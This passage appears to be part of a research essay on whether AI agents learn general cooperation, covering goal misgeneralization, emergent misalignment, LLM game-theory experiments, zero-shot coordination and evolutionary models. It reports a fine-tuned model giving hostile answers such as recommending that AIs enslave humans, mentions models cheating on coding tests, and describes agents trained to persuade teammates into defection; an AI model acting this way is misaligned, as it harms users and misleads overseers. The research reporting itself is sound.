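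The reasons the assistant gives for its conduct may also matter. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and training strengthens the reasoning along with the act. If the assistant writes that it should be honest because customers who discover a fault leave bad reviews, that gives it no reason to be honest with a buyer who can't leave a review. A reason such as not selling things under false pretenses also applies to the AI buyer.

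People do something similar when they apply a principle to a new situation. In *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that shard theory neglects such top-down influences, which could make human values less tied to the situations where people learned them. A general self-description could spread cooperation quickly, but an agent that reflects on its principles might also revise them, as Soares fears.

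### The coin and the cheese

Early experiments showed that an agent can easily learn the wrong thing from correct rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

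The reward had been accurate in every training level, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, but running right also led to the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, as one would expect from the bicycle example.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner et al., 2023) examines the internal workings of a similar agent, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese if it was close to the point where the two routes split.

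The researchers found 11 channels in the network, each a grid of internal numbers, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly control where the agent went by changing these numbers. This fits shard theory well, because the agent had more than one goal and its situation affected which one it pursued. But both agents started with no knowledge of the world, so a language model might generalize differently.

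### Misconduct that spread

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a language model can generalize much more broadly than its training seems to require. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

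In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class. The assistant wrote the same code, but this training did not make the model broadly hostile. Writing insecure code therefore mattered less than what it implied about the writer. Training on sabotage, unlike training on help for a class, could strengthen a general picture of an assistant that doesn't care about its users. Rewarding a model for cheating on coding tests can have similarly broad effects.

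Even so, the model behaved acceptably in most of its answers to questions that the researchers had picked partly because they brought out the problem. Training had made a bad character much more likely to appear, but had not replaced the old one.

### Whether good conduct spreads as far

The opposite experiment, training a model on good conduct, is harder to run because a model that already gives no hostile answers can't give fewer. To detect an improvement, researchers need a model that behaves badly to begin with or situations that can lead a well-behaved model to behave badly.

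*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used direct training on models that had become broadly hostile after narrow training. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior, which shows that a little good training can have wide effects. But the models had behaved well before the bad training, and restoring an old character is probably easier than creating a new one.

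Character training is meant to give a model a lasting personality instead of correcting one kind of reply at a time. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues (2025) described 11 characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They trained three small models on replies that fit each description and on text in which the models reflected on their own character. When users tried to talk the models out of character, the trained models stayed in character better than models given only instructions.

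This is encouraging evidence that a model's description of itself can stabilize its behavior. However, the method worked for malevolence as well as for care, so it makes good behavior more general only if the developers choose the character well. The tests also measured which traits appeared in the models' replies, not whether a caring model would give up something it wanted for another party, as cooperation requires.

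### A 48-fold difference between models

Games with payoffs come closer to measuring that. *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models differed little from one another in how well they coordinated or worked out an opponent's strategy, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate about 37 percent of the time.

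Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Anthropic's four largest models all scored between 69 and 71.5 percent, and the models that cooperated most also tended to show more trust in games about lending money. This suggests that training can produce a fairly general disposition.

However, a model that cooperated in 70 percent of prisoner's dilemmas did not ask for a smaller share when bargaining. Cooperation also sometimes changed sharply between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Affonso suspects that Anthropic's models are consistent because the company trains them on written principles, but comparing finished products can't establish the cause.

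The last round of a ten-round game helps test why a player cooperates, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Affonso interprets this as a sign that Claude values cooperation in itself, but concedes that the model may simply not have reasoned about the last round.

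A habit of copying the partner's last move could also explain the result. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. If it followed the same pattern in round ten, and 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate 0.59 × 92.8 + 0.41 × 4.5 ≈ 57 percent of the time. The largest models also played only against fixed strategies, usually once per combination of game and strategy. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a purely calculating player than they are for a value rather than a habit.

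### When models see more of the past

A model that copies its partner can get stuck in a cycle of retaliation, particularly if the partner copies too. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They told the players that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92 percent of its prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in 21 percent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at or above 95 percent.

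The content of the history mattered more than its length. In a game about trust, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. Writing out reasoning before answering could also reduce cooperation. In the game where this effect was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated every time when it answered immediately, but only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first.

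Models that behave this way may still value cooperation, because someone who values it may refuse to help a cheat. But here each player was dealing with a copy of itself, and both lost by holding grudges. They would have done better if they had also valued repairing broken relationships.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model to reason differently would help. They trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all of it from a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pool that grows before everyone divides it. The training spread to three games the model had not trained on. With 80 past rounds visible, the percentage of cooperative choices changed as follows:

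| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma, where the lower of two claims earns a bonus | 16.6 | 95.9 |

The researchers picked the training examples for their reasoning, not their choices, but 98 percent ended in cooperation. The model could therefore have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. The labels for the choices differed between games, so the model can't have learned only to repeat a particular answer.

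This is good evidence that the effects of training on reasons can spread in a helpful direction. But the reason that spread was instrumental: cooperation is worthwhile because the game will probably continue. The bicycle assistant might learn the same reason and be honest with every dealer it expects to meet again. Researchers could test whether a different reason would spread as far by training a second copy on examples of cooperating out of concern for the other player, then having both copies play a round they know is the last.

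### Cooperation at successive stages of training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, compared models from seven families at three stages: after pretraining, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and copies of each played one another for 200 rounds. One of the games was a donation game for three, in which a player can pay 1 point to give each of the others 1.2. The averages below are in percent or percentage points:

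| | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation across six games when players see 40 past rounds instead of 2 | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |
| Players who donate, with 40 rounds visible | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Extra restraint in sharing a common resource when another round is likely | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |

So later training made these models more sensitive to past rounds and, in the common-resource game, to what might happen next. Most of the added sensitivity to past rounds appeared after training on demonstrations, before any training on preferences or rewards.

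The pretrained models may not have been kinder, however. They donated about half the time whether a donation gave the others a lot or hardly anything, as they would if they were choosing at random. They responded more to the payoffs in other games, so they weren't choosing entirely at random. The later training also aimed at general helpfulness or, in one model family, at mathematics. These results show that ordinary training can weaken cooperation between copies of a model, but not what rewarding cooperation would do.

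The later models were not purely calculating either. The researchers also gave models at all three stages the same invented histories and a single decision in the public goods game. The models contributed about 74 percent of the time when told that the round was the last, and about 73 percent when told that another would probably follow. A player who wanted only points would have contributed nothing in the last round. The same models took less from the common resource when they expected another round, so their reasons for cooperating, or their habits, varied from game to game.

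In one of the families, further training in following instructions raised cooperation again, but long histories still reduced it more than they had after pretraining. Training can therefore raise average cooperation without removing this sensitivity to long histories.

A single decision can also be a misleading guide to how a model will behave over time. In one-off public goods games, models at the third stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those at the second. Over 200 rounds, that lead disappeared on average, although results varied widely between model families. Someone who tested the bicycle assistant on one sale could likewise conclude that it was fair, without seeing how it would act after a long dispute with the same dealer.

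## Does learned cooperation extend to unfamiliar partners?

In many experiments on cooperation between language models, every player is a copy of the same model. Copies can do well together by relying on shared habits that other partners lack. The problem predates language models, since researchers have long trained game-playing agents by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves. Two such agents can score almost perfectly together and then fail with an unfamiliar partner that has exactly the same goal.

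### Two pairs with opposite codes

Suppose a coin is in one of two boxes, and only one agent, the guide, can see which. The guide lights a red or blue lamp, then its partner, the seeker, opens a box. Both get 1 point if the coin is there. At first the guide picks lamps at random. If the seeker happens to find a few coins in the left box after seeing red, training makes both agents more likely to repeat the choices that worked, and red soon comes to mean left. Another pair that trains separately may settle on the opposite code, which works equally well.

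Each pair now scores 1 point every round. If the two pairs swap seekers, the first guide lights red for a coin on the left, and its new partner opens the box on the right. The new pairs score nothing, although guessing would average half a point. If half of all pairs learn each code, a guide and a seeker who meet at random also average half a point.

Suppose the guide can instead lift the lid and show the seeker the coin, but this takes time and lowers the reward to 0.9. Self-play favors using the lamps, which earns 1. With strangers, using the lamps earns only 0.5, so lifting the lid is much better. A developer who looks only at self-play scores will choose the agents that do worse with strangers.

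### Hints in a card game

Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play to prevent such codes. (Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without any practice together.) Their method looks for the policy π that maximizes

OP(π) = average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here J is the score that two policies earn together, and φ is a relabeling, such as swapping the lamps' colors, that leaves the game unchanged. In the coin game, the agent would train with a copy of itself that sees red as blue in half the rounds. Using the lamps then earns 0.5 on average, so the agent learns to lift the lid.

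Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints and try to play their cards in the right order, for a maximum team score of 25. Self-play agents invent codes here too. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play the first card from the left."

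Hanabi's five colors can be rearranged in 120 ways without changing the game, according to *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022). A secret meaning for "blue" is useless to a partner who may see blue as any of the five colors, but a hint that only points out the blue cards still works, because it points out the same cards whatever the color is called. Hu and colleagues found that their agents played better with unfamiliar AI partners than ordinary self-play agents did, and could also play with people.

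The method needs a list of the relabelings that leave the game unchanged, which is easy to make for colored cards but hard for most other activities. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoided the list by training a sequence of agents, each learning to play with the one before it. These agents got competitive results, including with a program that imitates human players. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead used relabelings that a program had learned. Its agents averaged 23.59 points with relabeled copies of themselves, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how well they play with strangers.

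### People in the kitchen

Self-play works well in competitive games such as Go, but less well in cooperative ones. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They imagine an agent that assumes the other player will always make the best move. If that player blunders in a competitive game, the agent gets 7 points when it expected 3, but in a cooperative game it gets 1 when it expected 8.

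Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* to test agents with people. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The study used five kitchens that required different kinds of teamwork. In one, the cooks had to avoid blocking each other as they moved around a ring.

Researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population of agents. For a third kind, they recorded people playing a cooking game together, trained a network to imitate them, and used that network as the agent's partner during reinforcement learning. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, with each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with imitated humans scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.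 The overall difference was statistically significant.

The self-play agents made mistakes much like the seeker's with the lamps. In the ring, they usually expected everyone to move in one particular direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for a person to deliver the soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom pot.

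The gap was smaller with real people than with a simulated human, probably because people worked out what the agents were doing and adapted to it. A good team score can therefore reflect the human's flexibility more than the agent's.

### More partners and more kitchens

Recording people for every new task would take a lot of work. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed a method that needs no human data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and builds on it. Developers train several agents by self-play from different random starting points and save copies of each at early, middle and late stages. They then train a new agent with all of these copies, which no longer learn, so that it practices with partners that differ in habits and skill.

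In the coin game, a seeker trained this way would encounter both codes. It could guess in the first round, check whether the coin was there, and use the result to determine what red meant. Over ten rounds with a stranger, it would average 9.5 points, compared with 5 for a seeker that had learned only one code and never adapted.

Practicing with other agents prepares an agent only for habits that some training partner has. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves. Agents that train for the highest score all learn to make onion soup, so an agent that practices only with them never meets a cook who prefers tomatoes. When it met one, it spoiled the person's plan. The person was competent but wanted something that the reward left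 out.

Developers can also train partners that have different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) tested this approach with 25 people in the ring kitchen. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher with the paper's best agent, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

Another option is to vary the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of working together, because a habit that depends on one kitchen's layout is useless in the next. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025, and according to Zhang and colleagues, an agent that trained only with itself, but in a huge variety of kitchens, became better at working with people.

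But training in varied surroundings doesn't completely remove arbitrary habits. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on a simpler game in which two players earn points by going to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. Agents trained separately in many kitchens also differed in some habits. When holding an onion just below a certain pot, some preferred to walk left and others to use the pot.

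Zhang and colleagues trained a population of partners in many kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners, again in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. It scored about twice as high as the agent trained through varied self-play in the game with two goals, when both the partner and the positions were new.

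In an *Overcooked* experiment, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent earned significantly more than any of the others and people found it less frustrating, although it had never trained in those two kitchens and most of the other agents had. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. It put its onion in the nearest pot and left a good partner to finish filling it, but when the partner was weak, it walked to the other pot and completed a soup by itself.

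By 2026, an agent could work well with an unfamiliar partner in a video game kitchen layout it had never seen. But the game was small, with familiar rules, and the agent still depended on the range of partners and layouts in its training.

### Unable or unwilling to help

Hanabi and *Overcooked* are team games, so they test whether an agent can coordinate with a stranger, but not whether it would give up points to help one.

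Players who fail to coordinate need a different remedy from players who are unwilling to help. If a guide and a seeker use opposite codes, letting them agree on one will fix the problem. If the guide earns a point whenever the seeker fails, agreeing on a code won't help, because the guide can lie. To tell which problem a new pair has, a tester could let the players talk and, in a separate test, make helping more rewarding. Improvement after talking suggests that they had failed to coordinate, while improvement after the reward change suggests that they had been unwilling.

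Du and colleagues point out that in games with conflicting interests, an agent has to work out which strangers to trust, so that it can cooperate with those who will cooperate too and resist those who would exploit it. Melting Pot, a collection of games that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, tests this by placing agents among players they never met in training. Some of its games are social dilemmas, so an agent can fail because it misunderstands the strangers or because it takes advantage of them.

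The results of such a test depend heavily on who the strangers are. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which helping costs 1 point and gives the partner 3. The newcomer earns:

| Newcomer | Partner copies its last move | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 20 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| **Copies the partner's last move** | 20 | −1 | 20 | 13 |
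| **Always defects** | 3 | 0 | 30 | 11 |

If the strangers always cooperate, a newcomer that always defects scores highest. If they all copy, a newcomer that always cooperates scores the same as one that copies. The newcomer that copies outscores both others only when the strangers are mixed. Even then, a newcomer's own score is a poor measure of how well it treats others. The constant defector outscores the constant cooperator on average because it gets 30 points from partners who always cooperate. A tester should therefore also count what the strangers earn.

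### Language models whose partners change

Language models have less trouble with secret codes because they all learned human languages and can explain what they mean. It is less clear how their willingness to cooperate depends on the partner.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated in 56.1 percent of their choices when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing. Reciprocity predicts this drop, since a partner who is about to leave can't return a favor. But people still cooperated sometimes with changing partners, so some of their cooperation must have had another cause, such as kindness, habit or confusion.

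The researchers gave the game to five small open models without training them, labeled the choices blue and yellow, and told the models to maximize their own points. Most of the models barely reacted to changing partners. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent. Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 percent, the opposite of the human pattern.

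These results show that the models made little use of what they knew about their partners, but they do not show that the models would tolerate exploitation. Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, and each round of mutual cooperation pays 3 points, so its partner must have cooperated every time too. The models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. Gao and Raffo seem to have run each model only once in each condition, and they recommend repeated runs.

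Models react when a partner cheats. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 fixed strategies. The models usually settled into cooperation with cooperative partners and defected more against partners that mostly defected. When a cooperative partner suddenly began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 percent. Singh and colleagues also compared the models with ten people, but they give contradictory accounts of which adapted faster.

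A model may therefore ignore a warning that its partners will change but still respond when one defects. This is a problem with strangers, because the model has already lost something by the time it sees the defection.

### A seed agent that persuades its team

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one cooperative model could persuade unfamiliar agents to cooperate. Two teams of five agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the members of each team took turns arguing for a choice, then decided by majority vote. Each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three of the rounds counted 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

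The seed agent is a copy of Qwen3-14B trained to produce arguments for cooperation similar to those written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. A team of five untrained copies of Qwen3-14B cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. Replacing one of them with the seed agent raised this to 62.2 percent, and a team of only seed agents cooperated in 95.6 percent of rounds.

The seed had learned to argue as well as to vote. When it could announce only its vote and not its reasons, the team's cooperation rate fell from 62 to 38 percent. The seed also persuaded agents it had never met in training. Among agents based on Llama, a model from a different developer, a single seed raised cooperation from about 65 to 92 percent.

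Persuasion worked just as well in the other direction. Another seed, trained to argue for defection, cut a Llama team's cooperation rate from 62 to 13 percent. An agent that a stranger can talk into cooperating in a few sentences has not necessarily acquired a cooperative value, since another stranger may talk it out of cooperating. Some of the effect lasted, however. After three seeds had raised a team's cooperation to 100 percent, the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents, and the team still cooperated 82.5 percent of the time. The new members could see how the earlier rounds had gone, so they may just have continued a successful pattern.

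Hsing and colleagues then put the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and must trade for whichever they lack. Agents could agree to a trade and then break their promises. Although the researchers told every agent to exploit others, the trained agents completed 91.5 percent of their trades, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained ones. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a different kind of game and withstood instructions to be selfish.

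All 100 agents in the successful Sugarscape population had the training, so that result is not evidence that a single trained agent, or seed, can change the behavior of a group. Another test mixed trained agents with untrained ones that had neutral instructions. The untrained agents completed about 35 percent of trades with each other when no trained agents were present, and only 38 percent when half the population was trained. In the team game, everyone hears the seed's arguments before voting, whereas Sugarscape agents meet in pairs.

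The training also taught the seed to ignore exploitation. The instructions for writing its training examples called for cooperation "even if exploited", and the researchers removed examples that argued for retaliation. According to Hsing and colleagues, their main experiments used an opposing team that always defects, although some of their totals don't fit such an opponent. Against that team, a team would lose 150 points by cooperating in all ten rounds and 75 by defecting in all ten. The seed would then be persuading its teammates to lose twice as many points so that the other team could gain 150.

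The two teams' combined total would still improve, from −150 to 0, and the researchers wanted to increase that total. Someone who cared equally about both teams might make the same choice. But rewarding a team that always defects teaches it to keep defecting, and an agent that cooperates no matter what its partner does will attract strangers who want to exploit it.

### Cooperating with everyone

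An agent that cooperates with every stranger may care about others in general, or it may not notice what the strangers do. One way to tell is to test whether it stops cooperating when its sacrifice helps nobody.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial models. Six players each start with 40 units of money and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a probability the players know. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

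When the probability of disaster is zero, the pool protects nobody and contributions are simply lost. Copies of four of the five models still contributed. The researchers then reworded the instructions neutrally, which made little difference by itself, and added that only the player's own money mattered. The average contributions at zero risk were:

| Model | Original instructions | Told that only its own money matters |
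|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

These contributions benefited nobody, so they weren't really cooperation. Even an agent that cared about the group would have kept its money. The contributions look more like a habit of paying one's share whenever there is a pool, which Claude and Gemini could evidently drop when their instructions mentioned their own interests.

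Some models adjusted to partners who didn't cooperate. When the other five players were simple programs that never contributed, a model contributing 2 units a round could be sure after six rounds that the group would miss its target, even if everyone contributed the maximum from then on. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing once the target was out of reach, while Qwen and Grok wasted another 12 and 11 units on average. The researchers didn't display the pool's total, so some of this waste may have come from arithmetic errors.

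Mixed groups also failed in ways that groups of identical models didn't. Gemini nearly always paid exactly 2 units a round, and six copies of it never missed the target. Qwen usually paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so one Qwen and five Geminis tended to end up with 118 units. These groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, which nobody could have predicted from Gemini's results with copies of itself. Groups of Claude usually still reached the target with one Qwen in the group, because Claude paid a little extra.

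An agent with a general concern for others would help a stranger who had done nothing wrong and could never repay it. It would also become more careful with a partner who kept cheating, and keep its money when giving it up helped nobody. A habit of cooperating produces only the first of these behaviors. Copying the partner's last move produces the first two, at least at the start of a game. Claude Opus 4.6's refusal to keep helping partners who defected in Affonso's games therefore doesn't establish concern either. None of these studies tested the same model in all three situations.

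## Does cooperation evolved in simulations last?

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won by scoring well with many different partners. It can never outscore its partner within a match, because it never defects more often than that partner does.

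Axelrod also ran simulations in which successful programs became more common. He and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can start among defectors, do well alongside many other strategies, and resist invasion once established.

Suppose, as before, that helping costs 1 point and gives the partner 3, and that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 20 points each. A permanent defector earns 3 points from a tit-for-tat player, who loses 1, and nothing from another defector.

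In a population of defectors who meet at random, tit-for-tat earns more than defection once it exceeds 1/18 of the population, or about 6 percent. A smaller group can succeed if its members meet each other more often than they would by chance.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, has this property. Their result holds when future rounds matter enough, which reciprocity also needs to work.

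Axelrod was still right in the weaker sense that no newcomer to a population of only tit-for-tat players can earn more than the residents. But some newcomers earn exactly as much, so selection doesn't stop them from spreading by chance.

One such newcomer might be more patient and retaliate only after two defections in a row. It earns 20 points with tit-for-tat, the same as everyone else. A few suspicious players might then appear, who defect in the first round and copy their partner after that. Tit-for-tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat earns about 9 points per game. The patient player overlooks the first defection and earns 17, so patient players spread. Once they are common, suspicious players spread too, because they earn 21 points from each patient partner.

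Every pure strategy has a similar weakness. It includes rules for some situations that never arise while everyone follows it. A mutant whose rules differ only for those situations earns the same score as everyone else until a third strategy brings them about.

### How retaliation disappears when nobody needs it

Unconditional cooperators are the simplest example. They and tit-for-tat players all earn 20 points from each other, so chance alone determines how common each becomes, a process biologists call drift. If each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the last, an evenly split population of 100 will typically shift by about 5 percentage points per generation, and one of 10,000 by about half a point.

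A permanent defector earns 3 points from each tit-for-tat player but 30 from each unconditional cooperator. If tit-for-tat has a share t of the population and unconditional cooperators have the rest, a rare defector earns an average of

3t + 30(1 − t) = 30 − 27t

This is more than 20 when t is below 10/27, or about 37 percent. Defectors can then invade, even though everyone was cooperating just before they arrived and nobody had become less generous.

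The unconditional cooperators soon die out because they lose 10 points to each defector they meet. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 1/18 of the population at that point, they recover and the cycle can begin again. If they have disappeared, defection lasts until mutation produces enough new reciprocators. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak described such cycles of cooperation and defection in 2005.

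A few defectors can protect cooperation. Tit-for-tat loses 9 fewer points to each defector than an unconditional cooperator does, so if 1 percent of partners are defectors, it averages 0.09 points more per game. This small advantage works against drift, through which a population without any defectors can gradually lose its defense against them.

Cooperation based on reputation has the same problem. Helping only those who have helped others protects the group from players who never help. But players who help everyone earn just as much when everyone helps, and if they take over by drift, those who never help can invade. In *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust*, simulated populations that relied on reputation went through endless cycles, with average payoffs moving between 0 and the maximum of 45.

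### What mistakes change

If players sometimes make mistakes, rules that would otherwise go unused begin to matter. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Permanent defection also meets this condition, because a permanent defector will defect whatever the other player does, so mistakes can make defection stable as well as cooperation.

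Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 1 point per round instead of 2 until another mistake breaks the pattern. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) found that the win-stay, lose-shift strategy did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation and chance moves. This strategy repeats its last move if that move earned 2 or 3 points and switches if it earned 0 or −1.

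Suppose two players follow this rule and one defects by accident. That player earns 3 and defects again. The other earns −1 and switches to defection. Both now earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the accident.

This strategy also prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading by random drift. If it defects by accident against one of them, it earns 3 points and keeps defecting, so it does better than they do. It therefore protects cooperation partly by exploiting players that never retaliate, which people probably wouldn't want a kind AI to do.

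Win-stay, lose-shift also lasts only if players lose fairly few points by helping. Over ten rounds, a permanent defector earns about 16 points against a win-stay, lose-shift player, less than the 20 that two win-stay, lose-shift players usually each earn when paired. But if helping took 2 points from the helper instead of 1, they would earn only 10 each, and defectors could invade.

### When the payoffs evolve as well

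All these examples keep the payoffs fixed, but evolution can also change how much a helper gives up and how much the recipient gains. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let payoffs mutate along with strategies. Cooperation fell sharply because of a trade-off between these two amounts, and the game eventually stopped being a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation can become easier to invade as it becomes more rewarding. Suppose a population evolves more generous help, which costs the giver 6 points and gives the recipient 9. Cooperators now gain 3 points per round instead of 2, so selection favors the change. But over a whole game, a defector now earns 9 points from tit-for-tat and 90 from an unconditional cooperator, while cooperators earn 30 from each other. Defectors can therefore invade once tit-for-tat falls below about 74 percent of the population,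 instead of 37 percent.

### Larger populations and more mutation

García and van Veelen (2018) extend the argument beyond pure strategies in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They report that every Nash equilibrium in the repeated game (a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone) can be destabilized by some sequence of mutants, so populations keep moving between equilibria with more or less cooperation. They think the players' intelligence may have little effect on these cycles, and that mutation matters more. If so, we shouldn't expect cooperation among AI agents to become permanent just because the agents become smarter.

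Mutation can also help cooperation last. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak found this in fairly small populations in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023). In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), Nowak simulated populations of up to 100,000. Most of his players had a separate probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last one or two rounds. They sometimes copied players who had earned more and sometimes switched to a random new strategy.

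When helpers gave up nearly as much as recipients gained, these populations went back and forth between cooperation and defection. But with strong selection, a population of 1,000 spent nearly all its time cooperating if between 0.5 and 5 percent of players mutated to a random strategy each generation. At rates below 0.01 percent, it spent more time defecting than cooperating. Above 5 percent, mutation outweighed selection and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

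Nowak found that cooperation usually ended because reciprocators became too lenient through drift. In large populations, mutation maintained a mix of strategies, which slowed this drift, but in populations of 100 it shortened periods of cooperation. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high even when helpers lost 99.7 percent as much as recipients gained.

This is consistent with Boyd and Lorberbaum's result, because a population with a changing mixture of strategies can keep cooperating even if no single strategy is stable. But it shows that their result is a poor predictor of how much a population will cooperate at a typical moment.

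Cooperation may still depend on which mutations are likely. Nowak's mutants tended toward extremes, such as almost always cooperating after mutual cooperation, and far fewer populations reached the maximum payoff when he removed this tendency. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, likewise found that other reasonable assumptions about mutation led to less cooperation than earlier models had predicted. For example, if the offspring of defectors can become unconditional cooperators but not reciprocators, those cooperators will lose points to every defector around them and probably die out before any of their own offspring can become reciprocators.

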